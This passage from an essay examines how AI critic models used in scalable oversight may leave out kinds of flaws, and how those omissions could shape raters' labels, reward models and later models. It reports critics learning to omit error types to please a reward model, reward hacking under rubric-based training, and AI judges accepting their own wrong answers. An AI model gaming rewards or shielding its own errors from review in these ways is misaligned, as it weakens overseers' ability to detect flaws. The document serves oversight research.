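A critique that caught the inserted bug had an obvious advantage in the ranking, which affects what the critic learns to mention. Suppose raters add 3 points for a comment that catches the inserted bug and subtract 1 point for any other comment, which they treat as a nitpick. If comments about shared references describe the inserted bug 40% of the time, each one gains 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points on average. If comments about misleading success messages describe it only 5% of the time, each one loses 0.8 points on average. The critic would learn to stop mentioning misleading messages, even if they are common in ChatGPT's programs. Real raters were less strict than this, since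 they sometimes preferred a model's critique to their own.

McAleese and colleagues report in an appendix that CriticGPT, when used without the search procedure described below, had learned to omit many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs, though they don't say which types. Compared with ChatGPT, this version did relatively better on inserted bugs than on ChatGPT's own natural mistakes, and its critiques of the latter could even be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. The researchers thought this was partly because it made fewer but safer claims, and partly because ChatGPT had received more training. Against a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, CriticGPT had both higher recall and higher precision on natural mistakes.

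The obvious remedy, training the critic only on unaltered programs, produced critics that did much worse in automated tests, on natural mistakes as well as inserted bugs. Raters also disagreed more about which critique was better when they had no reference bug (a known bug to check the critiques against). Without one, they had to work out for themselves whether an obscure complaint was true and whether something important was missing. The researchers suspected that these inconsistent rankings had produced a worse reward model.

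CriticGPT's training data included some unaltered programs. "LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" says that the large majority of the data came from altered programs, but its token counts imply a more even mix of about 7,300 altered programs and 5,700 unaltered ones.

The 2022 summarization critic learned by imitating critiques that people had written. Saunders and colleagues noted that it was therefore unlikely to produce a critique that no rater would have written. Such a critic can still help a rater who is tired or in a hurry, but it probably won't raise a kind of flaw that never occurs to raters.

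### How many comments to show

A critic model can also generate a correct criticism that the rater never sees. McAleese and colleagues used a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search, which generates many CriticGPT critiques and picks one to show the rater.

Each of CriticGPT's comments follows a highlight, which is a quotation from the answer. The search forces the critic to begin a highlight and generates four versions of what comes next. It keeps the two versions that the reward model scores highest, forces the critic to add another highlight to each, and again generates four continuations of each. After four rounds there are 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidate critiques. The search picks the one with the highest value of:

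rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights

Here rm_score is the reward model's score for the critique, num_highlights is the number of passages the critique comments on, and LENGTH_MODIFIER is a number the researchers choose. A higher modifier favours longer critiques.

Suppose the search produces three critiques of the /safedir program. The short one covers the path check and the printed error. The medium one also mentions the misleading success message and the read mode. The long one adds two invented problems. With made-up reward model scores, the totals are:

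| Critique | Highlights | rm_score | Total at modifier 0 | Total at 0.4 | Total at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 1.8 | **1.8** | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Medium | 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | **2.8** | 3.6 |
| Long | 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.6 | **3.8** |

At a modifier of 0, the rater gets the short critique, which doesn't flag the misleading success message even though the critic had found it. At 0.4, the rater sees that flaw and a nitpick, and at 0.6 the rater also has to reject two hallucinated flaws.

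McAleese and colleagues tried four modifiers, which gave averages of two, three, four and five highlights, and mostly used the one that gave four. They did not know which setting would be best for training, because finding out would have required collecting ratings and training a model separately for each one, which they considered too expensive.

The highlight format may also cause omissions. A critic that must quote a passage before commenting can easily point to one unsafe line, but some bugs arise from several lines that each look fine. The misleading success message in the /safedir program is an example. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that real bugs can be spread over many lines and said they had not investigated such cases.

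### Telling that an answer is poor and saying why

A model may detect that an answer is poor without being able to explain what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure this gap by training a single model to write answers, estimate the probability that an answer has flaws, and write critiques. Because one model did all three, they expected that if it could recognize a mistake when answering, it could also recognize that mistake when critiquing.

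The researchers put judging and critiquing on the same scale by using each to choose between two of the model's answers to the same question. In the judging test, the model's own probability estimates decided which answer won. In the critiquing test, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person decided whether each critique was valid and how severe the flaw was, and the answer with the less severe critique won. The researchers then compared the quality of the winning answers. For example, if the answers chosen by probability estimates beat a random answer 60% of the time, and those chosen by critiques do so 55% of the time, the gap is 5 percentage points.

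For summaries, choosing answers by the probability estimates gave better results than choosing them by the critiques, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. Results were mixed on artificial tasks where a program could check everything. The estimates worked better on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model has to make every statement in a list true at once and a critique names a false statement. The critiques worked better on adding six-digit numbers, where a critique names a wrong digit, and on multiple-choice reading questions. Saunders and colleagues found no clear trend of critiques catching up as models got larger.

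A gap in favour of the estimates doesn't prove that the model left out a flaw it could have described. Saunders and colleagues point out that the model might have recognized the writing style of a rater whose summaries tend to be poor. The test also gives critiques an advantage, because the model can guess at a flaw and the person can reject bad guesses.

McAleese and colleagues later found cases where critics did better than a classifier. They trained classifiers to predict whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. They tentatively concluded that training a classifier is not enough to extract a model's knowledge. A developer therefore can't rely on a classifier to identify every answer whose critique leaves out a flaw.

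Newer critics also fail more often at explaining a flaw than at finding where to look. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tested review agents, critics that can search a code base and run programs. The agents opened the file containing a known bug in 95.6% of runs, commented on that file in 80.2%, and identified the bug in only 56.2%. These figures don't show how often an agent suspected something was wrong but couldn't say what.

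### Blind spots shared with the answering model

Developers often build the critic from the same model that writes the answers. CriticGPT and ChatGPT, for example, started from the same pretrained model. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code for its Codex coding tool and to review that code. If the model doesn't know that startswith() is an unsafe way to check a path, it may write that bug and then miss it in review.

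Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Verification Mirage*, using six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times higher after adjusting for how lenient each model was in general and how convincing its errors were. A model that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept about 78% to 93% of its own.

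Even with the proposed answer hidden, the models made the same or a compatible error in 79% of cases when they answered the questions again from scratch. These models are much weaker than leading ones and gave verdicts on images instead of writing critiques, so the size of the effect may differ for leading models that write critiques.

A critic from a different company can have some of the same blind spots. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers subtract the agreement expected by chance:

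(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A simple version of the score counts two models as agreeing on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, they exceed that rate by 9 points out of a possible 18, so the score is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues use a refined version called CAPA, which accounts for the probability each model gives to every option and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

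Researchers compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. In another experiment, nine models judged whether other models' answers were correct. These judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Both findings are correlations based on multiple-choice questions, and most models in use now are newer than the ones in the study.

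More recent evidence suggests that leading models still differ considerably in the errors they make. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as they checked AI agents' work against rubrics. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. The errors may still be correlated, because if two models each made random errors on 15% of items, both would be wrong on only about 8% of the items that either got wrong.

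Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, ran a small experiment on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each containing five planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the outside models, so the gain over two Claude reviews may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. Because the errors were planted, the experiment can't show whether Claude tends to overlook mistakes it makes itself.

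OpenAI's own data are ambiguous. Trębacz and colleagues found that the Codex reviewer caught a larger share of known issues in code written by people than in code written by Codex. Authors also changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written changes, compared with 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex. Both differences are consistent with shared blind spots, but Codex's errors might also be harder to find. Trębacz and colleagues concluded that the reviewer was similarly effective on both kinds of code. However, their list of known issues came from an earlier version of the reviewer, whose findings people then confirmed. The list would omit any flaw that every version of the reviewer overlooks, so this test can't rule out blind spots that all versions share.

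### What critics caught and missed in 2025 and 2026

Critics have improved quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* gave review agents code changes containing 1,000 bugs that people had found in open-source software. Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. Opus 5 identified 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged and 64.2% of the bugs that people discovered only afterwards. So some of the flaws a critic misses are ones that human reviewers also tend to miss.

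Other tests give much lower figures. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 174 code changes that each had one known defect, and the best ones, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), none of eight models found more than 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Much of the difference probably comes from older models. Pereira and colleagues' own reviewers also worked from the changed lines, while the agents that did better could explore the whole code base. The definition of a flaw also matters, because human reviewers often raise design or style issues that a bug-finding critic would pass over.

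In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, the odds that agents reviewing code detected a bug were 2.6 times higher if it was visible in the changed lines than if finding it required other files, knowledge of the project or running the program. Agents also did worse on long changes, usability bugs and less severe bugs. Human reviewers were better than the agents at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs.

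Performance fell by up to 25.5 percentage points on two large private code bases, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) found a similar pattern in reviews with several rounds. Connections between distant parts of the code accounted for 23.4% of missed defects, and failures to grasp what the code was supposed to do for 22.3%.

Sometimes the answer itself misleads the critic. In a case from the testing tool Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the author's description both said it was correct. *From Static to Dynamic* attributes another 15.2% of missed defects to reviewers assuming too readily that someone had fixed a problem. This is a concern for critique-assisted rating because AI assistants usually explain their code, and a confident explanation could lead both the critic and the rater to miss a flaw.

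A critic model can find some of the flaws it misses if it checks its work further. When Pereira and colleagues had GPT-5.2 critique and revise its own review, it found 43.6% of compatibility defects, up from 12.8%, but there were very few such defects. The overall gain was not statistically significant.

### Why developers hold comments back

Developers of code reviewers usually prefer missing some flaws to raising too many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues say they accepted "modestly reduced recall" because people stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want comments that maximize:

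P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

The first term is the chance that the comment is right times the cost it would save. From this they subtract the cost of checking the comment, and the chance that it is wrong times the damage a false alarm does. Rearranging the formula shows that a comment is worth making only if its chance of being right is greater than:

(C_verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm)

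Suppose effort and harm are measured in the same units. Checking a comment takes 2 units of effort, and a false alarm does 4 more units of harm. A bug that would do 26 units of harm is then worth mentioning if the reviewer is more than 20% sure of it. For a bug that would do 6 units of harm, the threshold is 60%, and a bug that would do 2 is never worth mentioning. If the 26-unit bug took 12 units to check instead of 2, its threshold would rise from 20% to about 53%. A reviewer that follows this rule will leave out minor flaws, but also some serious ones that are slow to confirm, which may be the flaws a hurried rater is least likely to find alone.

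Anthropic also filters its automated code reviewer's comments. According to the setup instructions, several agents each look for a different class of issue, and a further step checks their findings to remove false positives. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that Anthropic's engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but it doesn't give the share of real bugs that the system finds.

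A reviewer whose comments are usually useful can still miss most defects. Pereira and colleagues judged 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. Someone who saw only its comments would probably think it was a good reviewer.

Instructions alone can change how much a critic reports. The standard review prompt in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* included an instruction to report only important findings. When the researchers asked for comprehensive reviews instead, the share of bugs that GPT-5.6 Sol found in its first five comments rose by about 5 percentage points, at a similar cost. Claude Opus 5 improved very little, perhaps because it already wrote longer reviews.

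OpenAI makes the opposite choice for the automated checks it uses while training models to write code. Trębacz and colleagues say that these checks should catch as many potential mistakes as possible, even if they are over-sensitive, and that using one checker both for training and for writing comments that people read risks failure at both. A critic that helps raters serves both purposes to some extent, because a person reads its comments and a developer then trains a model on the resulting ratings. Trębacz and colleagues don't discuss how such a critic should balance the two.

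## Whether critiques change which defects count in training

A critic that keeps overlooking one kind of flaw may seem to cost a developer only a few missed reports. Over several rounds of training, though, its omissions could change what counts as a good answer. The argument has five premises:

1. Critics leave out some kinds of flaw systematically.
2. Raters' reports follow the critique they see.
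3. The reward model penalizes the flaws that raters report.
4. The next answering model sheds those flaws and keeps the others.
5. The next critic learns from raters and data that the last critic has already influenced.

If all five hold, the standard applied in practice shifts without anyone deciding to change it. If critics seldom mention misleading success messages, like the one in the /safedir program, and raters seldom look for what critics don't mention, the standard for these messages can loosen even though nobody at the company thinks they are acceptable.

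The first premise has good support, since critics consistently miss some kinds of flaw across runs. The evidence for the later premises is progressively weaker.

### Two kinds of flaw over three rounds

An invented model illustrates what the argument predicts. Suppose answers contain two types of flaw, A and B, and critics are good at flagging A but bad at flagging B. Each type starts at 0.30 flaws per answer. In each round, raters detect some share of each type, and training multiplies that type's rate by 1 minus half that share. If raters detect 50% of a type, its rate falls by 25%.

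Unassisted raters detect 50% of type A flaws, which the critic flags, and 50% of type B flaws, which it does not. Assisted raters detect 90% of type A but only 25% of type B, because they search less for flaws the critique leaves out.

| Round | Unassisted, each type | Unassisted, total | Assisted, type A | Assisted, type B | Assisted, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
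| 1 | 0.225 | 0.450 | 0.165 | 0.263 | 0.428 |
| 2 | 0.169 | 0.338 | 0.091 | 0.230 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.127 | 0.253 | 0.050 | 0.201 | 0.251 |

After three rounds, the totals are nearly equal, at 0.253 and 0.251. But 80% of the flaws left with assistance are type B, compared with half of those left without it.

The company sees only the flaws its raters report, so with assisted raters it overestimates its progress. These raters report 0.345 flaws per answer at the start and 0.095 after three rounds, a fall of 72%, while the true number of flaws falls by 58%. The reported fall is larger because the remaining flaws are mostly the kind that assisted raters miss. Unassisted raters report half of all flaws throughout, so the number they report also falls by 58%.

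Narrowing explains only part of the lopsided mix. If assisted raters still detected 50% of type B flaws, the type B rate would fall to 0.127, as it does with unassisted raters. Type B would still make up 72% of the remaining flaws, because the type A rate would fall to 0.050. Even a critic that caused no narrowing would therefore leave mostly flaws it doesn't flag. The harm from narrowing is the increase in the type B rate from 0.127 to 0.201.

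The comparison also depends on how many rounds the company runs. In a fourth round, the total falls to 0.190 with unassisted raters and 0.203 with assisted ones, so assistance becomes the worse method. Assistance reduced type A quickly in the earlier rounds, so little of it is left to remove.

The effect of assistance also depends on how severe each type of flaw is. After three rounds, assistance leaves 19% more harm if a type B flaw does twice as much harm as a type A flaw, but 21% less if type A does twice as much as type B.

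The model assumes that detection rates stay fixed, that the two types of flaw are unrelated, and that only ratings affect them. Each of these assumptions could be wrong.

### How suggestions shift labels and criteria

Developers who started from GPT-4's code reviews found hardly any planted problems beyond those it listed, although it isn't clear how many they would have found without the reviews. For training, it also matters whether such effects persist when a company combines many people's judgments. They persisted in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, where five people labelled each of 200 quotations from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, choosing from 20 labels. A label counted if at least three of the five applied it.

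Without suggestions, people's pooled labels included 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. When people saw GPT-4's labels first, that figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The label for people who based their vaccine decisions on data went from 4 uses to 19, which moved it from the rarest motive in its group to a tie for second most common. Someone using the assisted labels to study why people got vaccinated would have reached a different conclusion about how important data was to them.

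The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. The researchers scored its labels against the pooled human ones using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels people had chosen after seeing its suggestions. When Llama, a model from Meta, supplied the suggestions, its score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. The two models' own labels matched only moderately, at 0.62, so the "correct" labels probably depended on which model supplied the suggestions.

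This experiment is a favourable case for the argument because the labels were matters of interpretation, the people were online workers, and they saw proposed answers instead of critiques. People already agreed closely with GPT-4 on one label, discussion of life after the pandemic, and there the suggestions did not change GPT-4's score. A bug that makes a program crash leaves much less room for interpretation than a person's motives do.

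People can also resist AI advice. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which drew on ten datasets, people rejected 80% of the incorrect AI advice that contradicted their first judgment. But they had already formed a judgment, unlike a rater who starts from a pre-filled critique. And if the critique omits a flaw, it contains no claim about that flaw for the rater to reject.

Raters also change their criteria while they work. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a model that extracted names from tweets. GPT-4 suggested criteria, and the practitioners could edit them, add their own and grade individual outputs as good or bad. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model did. For example, two of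 them first required every extracted name to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns.

Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". It supports the argument in one way, because it shows that people don't arrive with a complete standard that a critique would have to overturn. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised that GPT-4's suggested criteria matched what they wanted. The suggestions may have been good, but some participants may also have decided what they wanted by reading them. The study had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't separate these explanations.

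The same behaviour also counts against the argument. The practitioners noticed new kinds of failure because they were reading the outputs, and one said that users should have to look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. Raters who keep reading answers closely can therefore find defects that no critic has listed. Their standard drifts towards the critic's only to the extent that the critique replaces this close reading.

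Developers already compare reward models on tests made with AI-supplied criteria. For one such test, *RMB* (2024), students judged pairs of answers using a list of key features for each request, including five added by Claude 3 Opus. The researchers told them to pick the five features they considered most important before deciding. The students could still choose freely, but someone following this procedure is unlikely to give much weight to a quality missing from the list.

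### Why more raters don't repair a shared error

Companies often collect several ratings of the same answer and take the majority. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), this works only if each rater is right more often than chance and the raters' errors are not highly correlated. A critique that leaves out a flaw can cause both conditions to fail.

Suppose that two answers differ in only two ways: one has a type B flaw, and it also looks tidier. Raters who notice the flaw choose the sound answer. Of those who miss it, 70% choose the tidier one. The chance that the sound answer wins is then:

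| Raters who notice the flaw | One rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 72% | Over 99% |
| 25% | 47.5% | 46% | 31% |

Adding raters makes the correct result more reliable if half of them notice the flaw, but it makes the wrong result more reliable if only a quarter do. The raters' preference for tidy answers is the same in both rows, and only the detection rate differs.

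Raters without critiques at least make their mistakes independently, but raters who see the same critique may all miss the same flaw in an answer. If a critic flags a certain bug half the time, every rater accepts the comment when it appears, and nobody finds the bug otherwise, then a group of any size detects 50% of these bugs, the same as a single rater. Three raters who each had an independent 50% chance of finding a bug would together find 87.5%.

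People share many errors even without AI. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examined people who labelled pictures, judged emotions in recorded clips or made forecasts. Three people judging the same picture were all wrong 39 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. For the clips and the forecasts, the figure was 2.7 times. Some items are hard for everyone, which produces shared errors even when people don't influence each other.

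The forecasting data help separate influence from difficulty. Organizers randomly assigned forecasters to different kinds of training, and those with the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. But pairs of forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams, and for groups of three the ratio was 1.21. These comparisons accounted for each question's difficulty and each forecaster's accuracy. However, forecasters may not have joined teams at random, so teammates may already have had similar opinions.

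Raters who never meet can still rely on the same source. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI assistance with forecasting as a new kind of social influence, because many people privately consult one authoritative source. Their judgments look independent to whoever collects them.

A shared source can also make people's errors less alike. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), participants who had AI help while diagnosing scored 25.7 on a measure of common errors, compared with 47.1 for those without it. They were also more accurate individually and gained more from majority voting. This makes sense if the AI corrected mistakes that most people would have made. But the scores are averages, so errors could still have become more alike on the cases the AI got wrong.

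Companies can't rely on agreement among raters to tell these situations apart. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, all five people agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked alone, but on up to 38% after seeing those labels. According to the study, such agreement indicates reliable labels only if separate evidence shows that the suggestions are more accurate than people's own judgments.

#### Four people and one critique

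A very small trial shows what convergence around a critique might look like. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) took a paper that a machine learning conference had rejected after its four reviewers scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8. They had ChatGPT 5.1 write a critique of the paper without a score, and gave it to four new people with backgrounds in AI security or machine learning. These four scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6.

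On the conference's scale, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it. The range of scores shrank from five points to one, while the average fell only from 5.75 to 5.25. Wang and colleagues suggest that the long list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored everyone near the borderline. They also acknowledge that the critique may have biased all four judgments in the same way.

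The trial can't show that the critique caused the agreement. It used one paper, one critique and four people, with no comparison group. The researchers picked the paper partly because its reviewers disagreed so much, so a second group would probably have disagreed less even without AI. Four scores drawn at random, with replacement, from the original 3, 6, 6 and 8 would fall within one point of each other about 7% of the time.

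The two groups also did different jobs. The original reviewers wrote full reviews and gave these scores after the paper's authors had replied to criticism. The new group judged the critique, and two of its four members never opened the paper. Someone who has read only a balanced list of strengths and weaknesses has little basis for an extreme score.

The group did not adopt the model's opinion either. When the researchers separately asked ChatGPT to score the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8. If the critique influenced the four people, it did so through its points and how it presented them. The argument about training depends on this kind of influence, but four people are far too few to establish it.

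### From ratings to the next model

The third premise, that the reward model penalizes what raters report, follows fairly directly from how developers train reward models, provided that the reports also affect which answer raters choose. Suppose again that raters who notice a flaw choose the sound answer and the rest choose at random. If 90% of raters notice a type A flaw and 25% notice a type B flaw, the best-fitting reward model subtracts about 2.9 points for a type A flaw and about 0.5 for a type B flaw. If the penalties add up, five type B flaws lower the score less than one type A flaw does, so training would favour replacing one type A flaw with five type B flaws.

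Teaching raters how to compare behaviours can change the reward model learned from their preferences, for better or worse. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment that taught one group to prefer the behaviour that collected more reward, and another to prefer the behaviour that fell less short of the best possible choices. People's preferences moved towards the rule they had learned, and so did the reward functions fitted to those preferences. Teaching the second rule led to near-optimal behaviour more often than no such teaching did, while teaching the first led to comparatively poor results.

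A reward model may also penalize flaws that nobody reported. It scores whole answers, so if careless answers tend to contain both types of flaw, penalizing type A will also penalize some answers with type B. The two-flaw model treats the types as unrelated, so it omits this effect. This spillover would slow the shift, but it wouldn't help with flaws common in otherwise careful work.

Most of the evidence for the fourth premise, that training removes the reported flaws and leaves the rest, comes from training on rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, and a second model, the verifier, checked which criteria each answer met.

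They separated cases where the verifier credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet from cases where the rubric leaves out something important. The first resembles a rater misjudging a comment, and the second resembles a flaw that the critique doesn't flag.

A better verifier reduced the first problem. The researchers used three stronger models to check whether answers met the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the previous check. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

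But the better verifier didn't solve the second problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete, but less factually correct, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly gave credit for including things. Mahmoud and colleagues found that gains on such criteria went along with longer answers that made more claims, and each extra claim could be wrong.

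This is worse than the two-flaw model predicts, because in that model the neglected flaws still decline slowly. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) also found that some aspects of quality fell as the total rubric score rose, and that training favoured the aspects the rubric covered most heavily.

In these experiments, the rubric supplied the entire reward, whereas a rater with a critique gives an overall preference and can mark an answer down for something that nobody listed. Xia and colleagues recovered missing aspects of quality from an overall preference signal and added them to the rubric, which generally led to better answers. Overall preferences evidently contain information that rubrics leave out. Assisted raters can still provide it, but only about the parts of an answer they consider.

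Critics may also reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without real quality. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found less of it when training involved a debate between models. RLAIF is reinforcement learning with an AI in place of the human rater. One model solved problems, and another argued for or against the solution before an AI judge. Because the experiment had no human raters, it can't show whether people would stop looking for flaws the second model didn't mention. But it is evidence against assuming that adding a critic makes training worse.

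#### The missing comparison

The direct test would compare the flaws of a model trained on assisted ratings with those of one trained on unassisted ratings. McAleese and colleagues warned of "new consistent biases" in the labels but found this test too expensive, and no published study seems to have done it since.

The nearest case is *RoboJudge* (2026), which trained a judge model instead of an answering model. The judge scores AI-generated videos of robots and human hands handling objects. Three AI models proposed scores for 12,351 training videos. The researchers averaged these into draft scores, which people reviewed and revised. People scored 800 test videos themselves. For each video, one person assigned a label, another checked it, and an expert settled the final score.

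The trained judge's scores correlated at 0.72 with the human scores on the test videos, compared with 0.56 to 0.62 for the three models that supplied the drafts. Training on assisted labels therefore didn't limit the judge to the level of those models. The human revisions may explain the improvement, but averaging three models also cancels some of their individual mistakes, and the judge had specialized training that the three models lacked.

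The researchers trained no second judge on unassisted labels, so nobody knows whether such a judge would have done better. An overall correlation also can't show whether the judge learned to miss particular kinds of flaws. In one example, GPT-5.5, which helped to draft the scores, missed duplicated stickers and extra hands in a video. If people often left such omissions uncorrected, the judge could have learned to ignore those flaws and still matched human scores well on average.

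### What the next critic learns

Under the fifth premise, a one-off bias becomes a loop, because critics learn from raters' judgments of critiques, and earlier critiques may have influenced those judgments. The bias could also return more directly, through ordinary ChatGPT ratings. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT's reward model on comparisons of critiques and on as much ordinary ChatGPT rating data as they could include. If raters had used a critic to produce later ChatGPT ratings, a successor trained the same way would also learn from the earlier critic's influence.

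A model can rewrite even human explanations before they are used in training. In *RoboJudge*, people wrote short notes to justify their revised scores, and GPT-5.5 rewrote the notes as structured reasoning to train the new judge. Any point that GPT-5.5 dropped or softened would have been missing or weaker in that reasoning.

CriticGPT's training also pushed in the other direction, because raters looked for bugs to insert that the current critic could miss. This steers the next critic's training towards the current one's weaknesses. But it works only for bugs that raters think of inserting, and raters who have read hundreds of critiques may tend to think of the kinds of bug that critiques mention.

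Developers can also use critiques from people. *EnGRICH* used 60,000 pairs of answers, of which 12,000 had critiques derived from human feedback and 48,000 had only a label for the better answer. Human criticism on this scale could stop successive critics from drifting, provided that the people formed their opinions before reading a critic's.

The loop can therefore correct omissions as well as reinforce them. Suppose the developers in the two-flaw model discover the problem after the first round and improve the critic, so that assisted raters detect 90% of both types from then on. After three rounds, the rate of type B is 0.079 instead of 0.201, and lower than the 0.127 that unassisted raters achieve. If instead nobody notices and each new critic flags type B less often, so that detection of type B falls from 25% to 15% and then 5%, its rate after three rounds is 0.237.

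### Whether the new standard would be worse

Defenders of critic models can accept much of this without seeing it as a reason to avoid them. Unassisted raters also apply a standard that nobody chose. They differ in expertise and patience, but they overlook many of the same things, as the pictures and forecasts show.

The two-flaw model obscures this because it assumes that unassisted raters detect both types equally often. If they detected 70% of type A and 30% of type B, type B would make up 69% of the remaining flaws after three rounds, even without a critic. If they detected only 10% of type B, its rate after three rounds would be 0.257. A critic that raised detection to 25% would reduce that rate to 0.201, so the same assisted ratings would be an improvement. Whether a critic harms training depends on how its omissions compare with those of the people it assists, and developers can find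 that out only by continuing to collect some unassisted ratings.

For code, at least, automatic tests can also catch flaws. If tests catch half of the type B flaws that assisted raters miss, and training penalizes these flaws in the same way, the rate of type B flaws after three rounds is 0.097 instead of 0.201.

But tests cover only what somebody thought to test. For the /safedir program, an obvious test would ask for a missing file and check that the function returns None. The program passes that test but still prints its misleading success message, which a test would catch only if it also checked the printed output. Tests therefore guard well against unflagged flaws that break a program, but less well against confusing messages or code that is hard to maintain.

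One reply is that the critic's standard may be better. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists contributed 50 unpublished research problems with answers they had worked out themselves. GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The researchers had initially marked several of these 49 answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In each case, the model's answer matched the corrected solution.

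Other physics tests have had similar problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined failures on the physics part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. They attributed 86 of 98 errors to the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. If a model this good criticized answers to physics problems, raters who followed it would often replace a wrong standard with a right one, so moving away from unassisted judgment is not always harmful.

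The physicists could tell which standard was better because they could redo the calculation. Much of what raters judge can't be checked this way. Nobody can calculate how much it matters that a summary leaves out a detail, or whether an explanation is too long, so a standard for such questions could change a lot before anyone had grounds to call the change good or bad.

The physics errors also came to light because the model's answer differed from the experts', which gave the researchers a reason to look again. When a critic leaves out a flaw and the rater misses it too, their judgments agree, so nobody has a reason to check.

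## Ways to use critiques without narrowing the search

Developers who want raters to look beyond the critique can change what it contains, when raters see it, or how it is introduced. Researchers have tried all three, mostly with AI advice other than critiques. They usually measured overall accuracy, or how well people did when the AI was wrong. Only some experiments on medical images bear on real problems that the computer did not flag.

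The simplest change is to make critiques longer so that they flag more flaws. But longer critiques also contain more false complaints, as CriticGPT's length setting showed, and even the longest critique will omit flaws that the critic can't find.

### Evidence without a verdict

A critic could give raters the material they need to judge an answer and leave the judging to them. Jain and colleagues tested this with their AI fact-checker for Gemini's answers. The fact-checker splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, copies relevant quotations, explains what they imply about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers could therefore show raters some parts of its output and hide the rest.

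One study compared ten groups of about 72 people each on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. One group had no AI help. Eight groups saw different selections from the AI's search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence score. The last group saw two full fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one arguing that it wasn't. All the displays carried a warning that the information could be misleading.

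| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
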